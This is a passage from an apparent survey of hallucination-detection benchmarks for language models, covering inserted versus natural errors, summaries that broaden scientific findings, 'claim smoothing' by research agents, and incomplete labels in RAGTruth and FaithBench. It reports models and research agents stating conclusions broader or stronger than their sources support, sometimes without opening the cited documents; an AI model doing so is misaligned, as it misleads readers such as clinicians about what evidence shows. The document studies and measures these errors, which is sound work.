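But outputs with only subtle errors probably contain fewer errors, which alone makes them harder to flag. Perplexity Decider flagged 57% of outputs with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more. The comparison also combines conflicts with baseless content, so it can't show whether these judges have the same trouble with conflicts.

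### Tests with inserted errors

Natural errors of a given kind can be rare, so researchers often insert errors into correct text, which also lets them know exactly what changed. But some of these tests provide no source for the judge to check against, so they measure its knowledge of the world rather than its ability to check faithfulness.

| Test | What the judge sees | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
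| SummEdits | A source and an edited summary | Faithfulness |
| HalluciGen | A source sentence and two versions of it | Faithfulness |
| SciHallu | An edited paragraph and its surroundings, but not the original | Fit with the context, and knowledge |
| ReFACT | A science question and an edited answer | Knowledge |
| HADTest, as Liu and colleagues use it | A request and an edited answer | Knowledge |

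Harary and colleagues tested MiniCheck and MiniTruePrefixes on fragments of altered news summaries from SummEdits, and both missed roughly 30% of the unfaithful ones. The edits include swapped names, substituted words and added negations, and a human annotator judged whether each edited summary was still faithful. Harary and colleagues do not report results by type of edit.

Gogoulou and colleagues used the HalluciGen test, in which a judge sees a source sentence and two paraphrases or translations and has to pick the one with the hallucination. On English paraphrases, a small entailment classifier reached an F1 of 0.90. Llama 3 70B, the best language model on this task, averaged 0.86 over six prompts. It scored 0.69 when asked to pick the hallucination without a definition of the word, and 0.94 when asked which version supports the source.

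A small classifier can catch changes to a single detail under easy conditions, where the source is one sentence and the task guarantees that exactly one version is wrong. By contrast, Yu and colleagues argue that a judge may overlook subtle contradictions when it reads a long source in one pass. The HalluciGen researchers found no strong pattern across their eleven categories, but the English paraphrases include only 5 date errors and 9 number errors, too few to show whether dates are harder to catch than names.

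Results for newer models come from a related test, ContraDoc, which Liu and colleagues also used. It consists of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories, about half of them edited to contradict themselves. The judge can find the contradiction from the document alone, without a separate source or outside knowledge.

| Edit | Documents | Caught by GPT-6 Sol | Caught by Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
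| Negation or number | 63 | 90% | 86% |
| Content or fact | 306 | 71% | 55% |
| Perspective or emotion | 58 | 40% | 31% |
| New sentence inserted | 178 | 93% | 91% |
| Existing sentence replaced | 271 | 53% | 32% |

Changed numbers and negations were the easiest to catch. Contradictions were much harder to find when they replaced a sentence than when they were inserted as a new one. A replacement removes the original sentence, so the judge can't compare the two and must find a conflict elsewhere in the document. If the number edits were mostly insertions, that could partly explain why they were easier to catch.

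**SciHallu** has 62,596 paragraphs from papers published before AI-written text was common. GPT-4o-mini changed individual words, whole sentences or the paragraph's theme, or rewrote the paragraph faithfully. The model judging each paragraph is given the paper's title, its abstract and the neighbouring paragraphs. In one example, a historical figure's title changes from "Kepala Cutak" to "Kepala Pupuk". Without the original paragraph, the judge could detect this change only if the surrounding text repeated the correct title or the judge had learned it in training.

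| Model | Word edits flagged | Sentence edits flagged | Paragraph edits flagged | Faithful rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 82% | 86% | 87% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 92% | 82% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 36% | 49% | 3% |

The models differ more in how often they flag text overall than in which edits they miss most. When Hossain and colleagues also asked the models to name the level of each edit, none correctly identified more than 2.4% of the word edits. The researchers conclude that word edits are the hardest to detect. But Phi-4 had flagged 82% of these edits in the simpler test, which did not ask for the level, so its problem was mostly naming the level. The prompt described a sentence-level hallucination as one or more sentences with inaccurate or unsupported content, which also fits a sentence with one wrong word.

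**ReFACT** contains 1,001 answers from a Reddit forum on science. A language model altered each one by either negating a statement or replacing a technical term throughout, for example "your DNA" with "your RNA". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged 67% of answers correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. Its accuracy fell to 60% when it saw the original and altered answers side by side. GPT-4o located 66% of the negated statements but only 47% of the replaced terms. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the target was a whole sentence for negations and a short phrase for replaced terms, and a prediction counted only if it overlapped the target by at least half.

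Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 cases in which models pointed to the wrong place for a replaced term, and found that 91% of the selections shared no characters with the actual error. The models often picked a prominent technical term instead. This could mislead a user who trusts the highlighted words, even if the model is right that the answer contains an error.

In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 sentences that each combine two claims, some of them false. One says the Eagles broke up in 1976, "the same year that Mao Zedong died". Mao did die in 1976, but the band broke up in 1980. The best of five small open models handled both claims correctly in 48 of the sentences.

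Xu and colleagues made the HADTest test set for HAD by having GPT-4o insert one error into each answer, which two annotators then checked. Liu and colleagues tested judges on only the errors about the world, without giving them a source. GPT-6 Sol missed 28% of the answers that contradicted a known fact, such as a date or number, but only 8% of the answers that contained invented information. The five decision models also did better on answers with invented information.

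### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

The gap between contradictions and inventions reverses on natural errors. Liu and colleagues also tested the judges on FAVABench, a collection of answers by ChatGPT and Llama in which human annotators marked the errors. Here are GPT-6 Sol's results on both:

| Kind of error | Inserted: missed | Inserted: false alarms | Natural: missed | Natural: false alarms |
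|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 28% | 12% | 17% | 48% |
| Fabrication | 8% | 7% | 41% | 22% |

On natural errors, GPT-6 Sol missed more fabrications than contradictions, although its balanced accuracy was nearly the same for both (68% and 67%). The difference from HADTest is partly due to the categories. Most fabrications in FAVABench are subjective or unverifiable statements, while those in HADTest are invented entities and false attributions. Natural answers can also contain several errors, which gives a judge more chances to detect one. Still, a developer who relied on HADTest alone would be wrong about which errors this judge is likely to miss.

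Labels based on world knowledge can also go out of date. One FAVABench answer gives the number of countries that use the euro as 19, and the annotation corrects this to 20. The answer was right until the end of 2022, and the correction has been wrong since Bulgaria joined in January 2026. Labels for faithfulness to a fixed source don't have this problem.

Inserted errors tend to be short. The wrong passage averages 4.2 tokens in the SummEdits fragments and 11.8 in the RAGTruth fragments. The SummEdits fragments come from only 25 documents, so a detector's score may depend on a few topics. Gogoulou and colleagues warn that their handmade errors may not reflect real ones, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lack the full complexity and ambiguity of natural errors.

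The way researchers select inserted errors can make them easier or harder to catch. For each hallucinated paragraph in SciHallu, GPT-4o-mini wrote five versions, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest combined score for similarity to the original, similarity to the abstract and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. This favours fluent text but also larger changes in meaning, so it probably removes some of the subtlest errors. ReFACT selected for plausibility instead. Its annotators accepted only 57% to 58% of the altered answers in one batch and rejected others for reasons such as being incoherent or still true.

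Inserted errors may also be more arbitrary than natural ones. A model told to change 120 can choose 170 or any other number, whereas a model that makes a mistake while summarising is more likely to substitute more familiar text, such as by changing Joe Doe to John Doe. A useful test would insert both kinds of change into the same sentences and compare how often detectors miss each.

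## Generalisations that the source does not support

A language model can generalise beyond its source by merging several narrower facts into one statement or by dropping a limit that the source places on a finding, such as a group of patients, a dose or a period. Both shorten the text, as a summary is meant to, so it is harder to say what counts as an error than it is with a wrong date.

### Merging facts

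Harary and colleagues printed one example from their error analysis, a summary that merges separate accusations. The source is a news report about three women arrested in one week on terror charges. The FBI charged one of them with trying to travel abroad to fight for ISIS, and prosecutors accused the other two of planning to build a bomb for attacks in the United States. The model's summary, with a name and city omitted here, reads "Three women ... were charged with attempting to join ISIS". An early version of the researchers' detector accepted it.

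All nine of these words occur somewhere in the news report, and each part of the sentence has a match there:

| Part of the summary | Match in the news report |
|---|---|
| "Three women" | Three women arrested in one week |
| "were charged" | Terror charges against all three |
| "with attempting to join ISIS" | A charge against one of them |

The error is in how the parts connect, so a detector that looks for a match for each part will miss it. Splitting the sentence into claims may not help either. A splitter could produce "three women faced terror charges" and, for the woman the summary names, "she was charged with attempting to join ISIS", which are both correct. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the summary with the source for each of the three women separately. For two of them, the summary reports an accusation that nobody in the source makes.

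One supporting case shows that at least one woman faced this charge, but not that all three did. Some detectors use a rule that works only for the weaker claim. In its first pass, Yu and colleagues' checker reads the source in overlapping chunks and accepts a claim if one chunk supports it and none contradicts it. Nothing in the news report flatly contradicts the summary, because a person accused of planning a bombing could also be charged with trying to join ISIS. That leaves the error to be caught in the second pass, which compares the claim with the whole source.

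The summary that turned the "easiest" place from which to enter Syria into a "common route" appears to come from the same news report. Neither RAGTruth's annotators nor LettuceDetect marked the change, which is easy to miss because the model replaced one property of the route with another that often goes with it. Yu and colleagues class it as an unsupported generalisation, though it could also be called an inferred claim. Their new label covers the whole phrase, including the purchase of a visa to Turkey, which the source does support. A detector that marked only the word "common" would therefore have found the error but would get little credit in a character-level score.

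### Dropping the limits on a finding

Research findings are limited by who took part, how long they took part, what dose they received, and what the comparison was. Business reports have similar limits, so Pawar and colleagues included them in some of their invented finance texts.

A summary that drops these limits often contains a generic statement, or "generic". *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues) gives the example "birds can fly", which has no quantifier such as "some" or "most" and remains true even though penguins can't. Generics are hard to check because one counterexample does not refute them, and it is unclear how many would.

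Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. These were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full-length clinical articles. The researchers looked for three shifts, shown here with shortened versions of their examples:

| Shift | Original | Summary |
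|---|---|---|
| Limited or quantified claim to generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing blood clots after a hip or knee replacement. |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats. |
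| Description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention. | Patients with cardiovascular disease should consider the Mediterranean diet. |

The past tense ties a result to the people in the study. A text counted as generalised if its conclusions contained any of the three broader forms, even a single present-tense verb. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the 200 abstracts, 51 of its summaries introduced a generic, 41 moved from past to present tense, and 5 turned a description into a recommendation.

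### How often models broaden findings

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far the number of generalised summaries exceeded 20. They used three prompts: a plain request, one with an instruction to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
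|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The top three rows give the paper's headline range of 26% to 73%. The 73% figure understates the problem, because only 80 of the abstracts had no generalised conclusion, and LLaMA broadened the conclusions of 73 of those.

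Claude models had the lowest rates, from −1% to 20%. The negative rate means that Claude 2's summaries contained one fewer generalised conclusion than the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals, and recommend Claude for this work. But the newest Claude model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a rate of 20%, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21%. The difference from the abstracts was just significant for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) and narrowly missed significance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064), which is no reason to prefer one model to the other.

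The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full clinical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for clinicians. The models' summaries were more likely to contain a generalised conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds are the number of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the number without one, so this does not mean that the models generalised five times as often. If 40% of the specialists' summaries had contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would correspond to 76% of the models'. The figure also combines models with very different results. The regression coefficients in the paper give an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, and about 29 for DeepSeek.

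Across the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the prompt against inaccuracies as with the plain request, although the confidence interval (1.11 to 3.26) leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt also doesn't mention scope. If a model treats "did" and "does" as equally accurate, asking for accuracy wouldn't make it keep the past tense. This would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it increased generalisation.

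Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, helped more. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Only 400 of the summaries were written at 0, and many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to overgeneralise from their training texts, since researchers also generalise too freely, for example from Western samples to all people. Another possible cause is that the people who rate answers during training prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable.

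### When a generalisation is warranted

Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the baseline and counted broader conclusions as errors, without judging whether they were true. They accepted that evidence can justify a generic and that generics can make research easier to understand. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that this baseline makes ordinary summarising look like a fault. Abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. Researchers generalise much further in their discussion sections, and people read summaries partly to learn what a finding means. Grawitch thinks the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but doesn't show which departures are unreasonable.

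This objection is convincing for some changes of tense. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower risk of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded the surgery "is associated" with a lower risk. The summary still names the patients and the comparison, and few readers would be misled.

The objection is weaker when a summary leaves out the limits themselves. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and it did not mention safety. Other trials may well have shown that the drug is safe. The summary would then be factual but still unfaithful, and it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what this trial found. A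 summary also doesn't need to generalise to be useful. The specialists' summaries did not contain significantly more generalised conclusions than the articles did, but the specialists were writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a university press office might generalise more.

Grawitch's argument also assumes that abstracts are more cautious than the papers they summarise, which may often be wrong. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles from eight journals claimed the article's main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the sections were similar. The ratings measure certainty, not scope, and no human checked them. But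 if abstracts already overstate their findings, a summary that broadens an abstract moves further from the paper.

The baseline may also be changing. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging in machine learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, while assertive language stayed about the same. As abstracts contain less hedging, model outputs could match them more closely without becoming any more cautious.

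The original text is still the right baseline for detection, because a program checking a summary has nothing else to compare it with. But a yes-or-no label treats a change from "was" to "is" the same as the loss of a dose, a time limit and a comparison, so a graded score makes more sense. *RIGOURATE* (2026) trains models to score scientific claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (overstated), based on the evidence for them.

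### Newer models and research agents

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. Grawitch ran their three prompts on their own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. The test was informal and used only one paper, and other studies of newer models are less encouraging.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. The prompts prohibited information that was not in the trial record. One annotator rated a sample of 51 summaries on six scales from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average was 1.55, for claims that go beyond what the trial data support, compared with 2.29 for numerical accuracy. An average that low means at least 45% of the sample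 got the lowest rating. However, the scale covers all unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how many were generalisations.

*Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that argumentative essays by language models contained more generics than those by people. The essays had no source to follow, so this is evidence of a habit of style rather than of unfaithfulness, but the habit could carry over into summaries.

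The most detailed recent results are for research agents, systems that search the web, read many documents and write a long report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied what they call smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support it at least in part, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their measure, SmoothScore, works in four steps:

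1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping their hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, one prompt collects supporting evidence from every document the report cites. Another collects evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. A model groups the evidence by the aspect of the conclusion it concerns.
4. GPT-5 gives the conclusion a score from 1 to 5, based on the smallest repair that would make it faithful.

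A score of 1 means the claim needs no repair, and 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means something important has to change, such as the scope or the degree of confidence. A 4 means the conclusion must become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a 5 means it has to be replaced. The judge also considers how strong a claim is, since one sound counterexample refutes a claim that something "always" happens but not that it "generally" does. This partly answers Grawitch's objection, because SmoothScore compares a claim with its evidence rather than with the wording of an abstract.

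The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. These are the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench:

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

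On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's claims scored 3 or more. The Claude models did worse than the two GPT models, unlike in the 2025 study, but the two studies' tasks differ too much to show that either company's models have changed. Gemini Deep Research cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports on ResearcherBench, so it had more evidence to reconcile.

Some unsupported generalisations combine findings that the sources support only separately. In one report, an agent wrote that combining three techniques "ensures" that very large models can run without a sharp rise in response time. Each technique can reduce computing costs in some settings, but none of the cited documents tested all three together. Other claims leave out the limits of a finding, such as one that presents the advantages of certain image-recognition models in particular comparisons as true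 of a whole family of models. Others exaggerate how fully a problem has been solved. One report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only reduces. Singha Roy and colleagues do not report how common each pattern is.

One cause may be that the agents rarely open the documents they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of them and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which in Luna's case were mostly short excerpts. A claim may therefore be faithful to the excerpt the agent saw but too broad for the full document, and a detector given only the excerpt could not identify the error.

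To test this, the researchers had both models write their reports again, with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. This table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
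| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change was enough alone, but together they more than halved the share for both models. The instructions dealt directly with the strength of claims, which may be why they helped when Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy did not. A quarter of Sonnet 5's claims still needed an important correction, even though it had all the documents.

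### What is known about detectors

Peters and Chin-Yee, and Fomsgaard and colleagues, measured how models write but did not test whether detectors would catch the unsupported generalisations. Williams also ran a small NLI model on all 1,800 summaries in the study, but averaged its scores over the sentences of each summary, which can hide a single overbroad sentence. The direct evidence in this section on the detectors that most developers use is limited to two examples. The early version of Harary and colleagues' detector accepted the claim about the three women, and LettuceDetect missed the "common route".

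SmoothScore is itself a detector, and its developers compared its scores with those of two human annotators, who scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. The annotators gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5's scores were nearly as close to the first annotator's (56% and 93%). But that annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. By the annotator's standard, more than a third of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, so the rates for the seven systems are probably too high.

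The choice of judge also makes a large difference. These are the average scores for the same 73 claims:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put the systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. GPT-5 scored Luna, which OpenAI also makes, more leniently than the annotator did, and the other two systems more strictly. It may be biased towards a related model, but with so few claims per system, this could easily be chance. The gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research is 0.75 points by the annotator's scores and 1.33 by GPT-5's, so the main results may exaggerate the differences between systems.

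Peters and colleagues' survey of how broadly people and models take research findings to apply suggests another reason why language models may misjudge generalisations. It also asked how credible the findings were. The table shows how each group's ratings, on five-point scales, differed from those of laypeople:

| Group | Breadth of generics | Credibility of generics | Change in breadth from generic to past tense |
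|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.28 |

DeepSeek rated the same generic sentences about one point broader than biomedical researchers did. This alone could make a model a stricter judge, since it would see a generic as going further beyond a limited finding. The last column suggests that models could instead be more lenient. Psychologists and biomedical researchers lowered their ratings for the past tense more than laypeople did, while the models lowered theirs less, if at all. A model that interprets "reduced" almost as broadly as "reduces" may not flag a summary that changes one to the other. The survey did not test this, because it never showed a source and a summary together.

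The models also differed in the wording they preferred. When asked how best to report a significant finding of medium size, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, giving as reasons that the wording was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, even though it rated generics as broader than any other group did. A model's preferred wording is therefore a poor guide to how it would judge someone else's wording.

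A proper test would measure a detector's recall on generalisations separately. RAGTruth's original labels don't allow this because they have no class for generalisations. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors they added to RAGTruth by kind, and generalisations were the largest group, but they did not report how many generalisations each detector caught.

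## Errors missing from the benchmarks themselves

RAGTruth's annotators left many subtle errors unmarked, which affects both the detectors trained on their labels and the tests that use them.

### How a missing label distorts results twice

As with LettuceDetect, a detector trained on incomplete labels can learn to accept the errors that annotators overlook. If the test labels are also incomplete, the detector scores higher for accepting such errors, because flagging an unmarked error counts as a false alarm.

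Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers, 40 of which contain a hallucination. The annotators caught the 20 obvious hallucinations and missed the 20 subtle ones. Detector A, which was trained on labels like these, flags 18 obvious hallucinations, 2 subtle ones and 2 faithful answers. Detector B is stricter and flags 19 obvious hallucinations, 17 subtle ones and 4 faithful answers.

| Labels | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
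|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | A | 82% | 90% | 0.86 |
| Annotators' labels | B | 48% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Complete labels | A | 91% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Complete labels | B | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

On the annotators' labels, A looks much better than B, although it misses half the hallucinations. B's 17 correct flags on subtle errors count as false positives because the labels omit those errors, and this lowers its precision. Tuning B to improve its score would therefore make it worse at detecting hallucinations.

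Better labels have also changed real rankings, though less dramatically. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared ten fact-checking models before and after correcting a test set's labels and removing ambiguous cases. Four models with similar scores, including MiniCheck, changed places in the ranking.

### How RAGTruth's labels grew

Two people annotated each answer in RAGTruth. According to Greyling, who blogs about language models, they agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled large differences. High agreement doesn't rule out missed errors, because two people who overlook the same error also agree. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, both will miss it 49% of the time.

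The company Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of the test answers and summaries and published the result on Hugging Face as RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*). Yu and colleagues report that two annotators reviewed each text independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Blue Guardrails sells a hallucination detector, so it benefits if existing labels and the detectors trained on them look poor. For its *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, the company ran its own detector and six others on a medical benchmark it had also built. Its detector classified 94.4% of the answers correctly, and none of the others got above 62.3%. A company that both writes the labelling rules and builds the detector can easily end up fitting one to the other. This is a good reason to have someone else check the RAGTruth++ labels, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

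Yu and colleagues, who also had a detector to test, relabelled all 2,675 outputs in RAGTruth's test data to make RAGTruth-Enhance:

1. A language model judged every output and flagged the 1,546 on which it disagreed with the original labels.
2. Two of the researchers reviewed each flagged output independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.
3. They kept the original labels for the other 1,129 outputs, after checking a random 70 of them.

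The original annotators had marked 943 outputs as hallucinated, and the reviewers found errors in another 676. Yu and colleagues report a new total 1.68 times the original, or about 1,584, so the reviewers presumably also cleared about 35 of the original 943. The share of outputs marked as hallucinated rose from 35% to 59%.

The number of marked spans in RAGTruth-Enhance grew by a factor of 3.1, far less than the tenfold increase in RAGTruth++. This is mostly because RAGTruth++ started with fewer marked errors, since it leaves out texts written from structured data, where the original annotators had already marked many. The reported figures imply roughly 5,200 spans in RAGTruth-Enhance, or about two per output, close to the density in RAGTruth++.

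Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 spans they added:

| Kind | Added spans | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The "easiest" place to enter Syria becomes a "common route" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fall ill; the model writes "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | A fraternity would need to establish damages; the model writes that it cannot |
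| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | A plaintiff called "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

The table counts errors that human annotators missed, not errors that detectors missed. Yu and colleagues don't report detectors' recall for each kind of error, and a detector could be good at catching exactly the errors that people overlook, such as mismatched counts. The table also excludes the errors that the original annotators marked, so it doesn't show how common each kind is in RAGTruth as a whole.

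### Oversight or stricter rules?

An added label can mean that the original annotators overlooked an error or that the new reviewers applied a stricter rule. Yu and colleagues required the source to support every claim, even plausible or true ones.

The kinds of error roughly indicate how many of the added spans are oversights and how many are matters of judgment. A wrong count or name is an error under almost any rule, including RAGTruth's own. The numeric and prior-knowledge groups make up a third of the added spans, and most of these are probably oversights. Generalisations and inferences make up 56%, and careful annotators could disagree about many of them.

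Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, measured one type of debatable case separately. They labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, with a class called "out-dependent" for sentences that follow from the source only with the help of outside knowledge. If *D* is the source, *E* is outside knowledge, *s* is the sentence and ⊨ means "entails", the definition is

*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*

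In one example, the source says Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call the summary faithful, but someone who didn't know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket could not confirm it from the source.

Averaged across models, about 9% of sentences were out-dependent, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. If GPT-5 produces out-dependent sentences at the average rate, counting them as hallucinations would raise its rate from 6% to about 15%. A stricter rule can therefore cause a large increase even if nobody overlooked any errors.

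Yu and colleagues' method of finding errors may also have inflated their count. Language models that look for hallucinations tend to flag too much. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to mark hallucinations with RAGTruth's own prompt. In a sample of its results, most flags were correct, clear misses were rare, and the main fault was flagging faithful text. A model like this makes a good first filter if the reviewers reject its incorrect flags.

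It is unclear how often Yu and colleagues changed the original labels. They give 1,546 both as the number of outputs the model flagged and as the number whose labels differ from the originals. If both counts are right, the reviewers changed something in every flagged output.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) similarly reviewed two older sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every summary. Two of the researchers, who could see the original label and the models' reasons, then reviewed 141 summaries on which the label and the models did not all agree.

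| Both models' verdict, against the original label | Summaries | Reviewers sided with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 44 | 43 |
| Faithful | 40 | 27 |

Some of the original labels missed hallucinations and others flagged faithful summaries, so the corrections partly cancelled out. The share of hallucinated summaries rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% in SummEval, much less than in RAGTruth. The rise in SummEval was small partly because a summary counted as hallucinated if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency, so an error was missed only if all three gave full marks.

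Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' reasons can influence reviewers, but some deference to the models may be justified. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had experts relabel cases in which models disagreed with a benchmark. When the models were most confident, the experts agreed with them more often than with the original labels. The models were less reliable in cases where they were less confident.

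Yu and colleagues may also have missed errors. If the language model and the original annotators both overlooked an error, the output was among the 1,129 that kept their labels. The researchers checked 70 of these and report an accuracy above 98%, so at most one label was wrong. If one was, the error rate across all 1,129 could plausibly be as high as 8%, or nearly 90 outputs.

Even if the reviewers were wrong about half of the 676 outputs, RAGTruth's original annotators would still have missed more than a quarter of the outputs that contain a hallucination.

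### FaithBench and the choice of hard cases

FaithBench has more careful labels, but its texts were chosen in an unusual way. Bao and colleagues didn't want to spend annotators' time on obvious cases, so they first ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models. They favoured passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The final benchmark has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

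The best detector, RAGAS running on GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when prompted directly as a judge, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50% and 55%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were clear hallucinations that the detector had accepted.

These scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong. If each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, their average accuracy on the summaries where they disagree would be only 76%.

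This selection can also leave out the subtlest errors. A summary with a hallucination that all five detectors missed could enter the benchmark only if the detectors disagreed about other summaries of the same passage.

Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes the detector HHEM. This does not appear to have helped HHEM, whose three versions scored between 48.7% and 55.3%.

FaithBench's classes for debatable cases affect how the summarising models compare. The class "unwanted" covers clear hallucinations that a reader would not accept. The table shows the share of summaries with a hallucination as the definition widens to include "questionable" cases and then "benign" additions:

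| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With benign as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of the ten models under the narrowest definition of hallucination but comes seventh under the widest, because it often makes additions that readers would welcome. To score detectors, Bao and colleagues counted questionable cases as hallucinations and benign ones as faithful. A detector therefore loses points for flagging a true but unsupported addition, even though the flag is correct under a strict definition of faithfulness.

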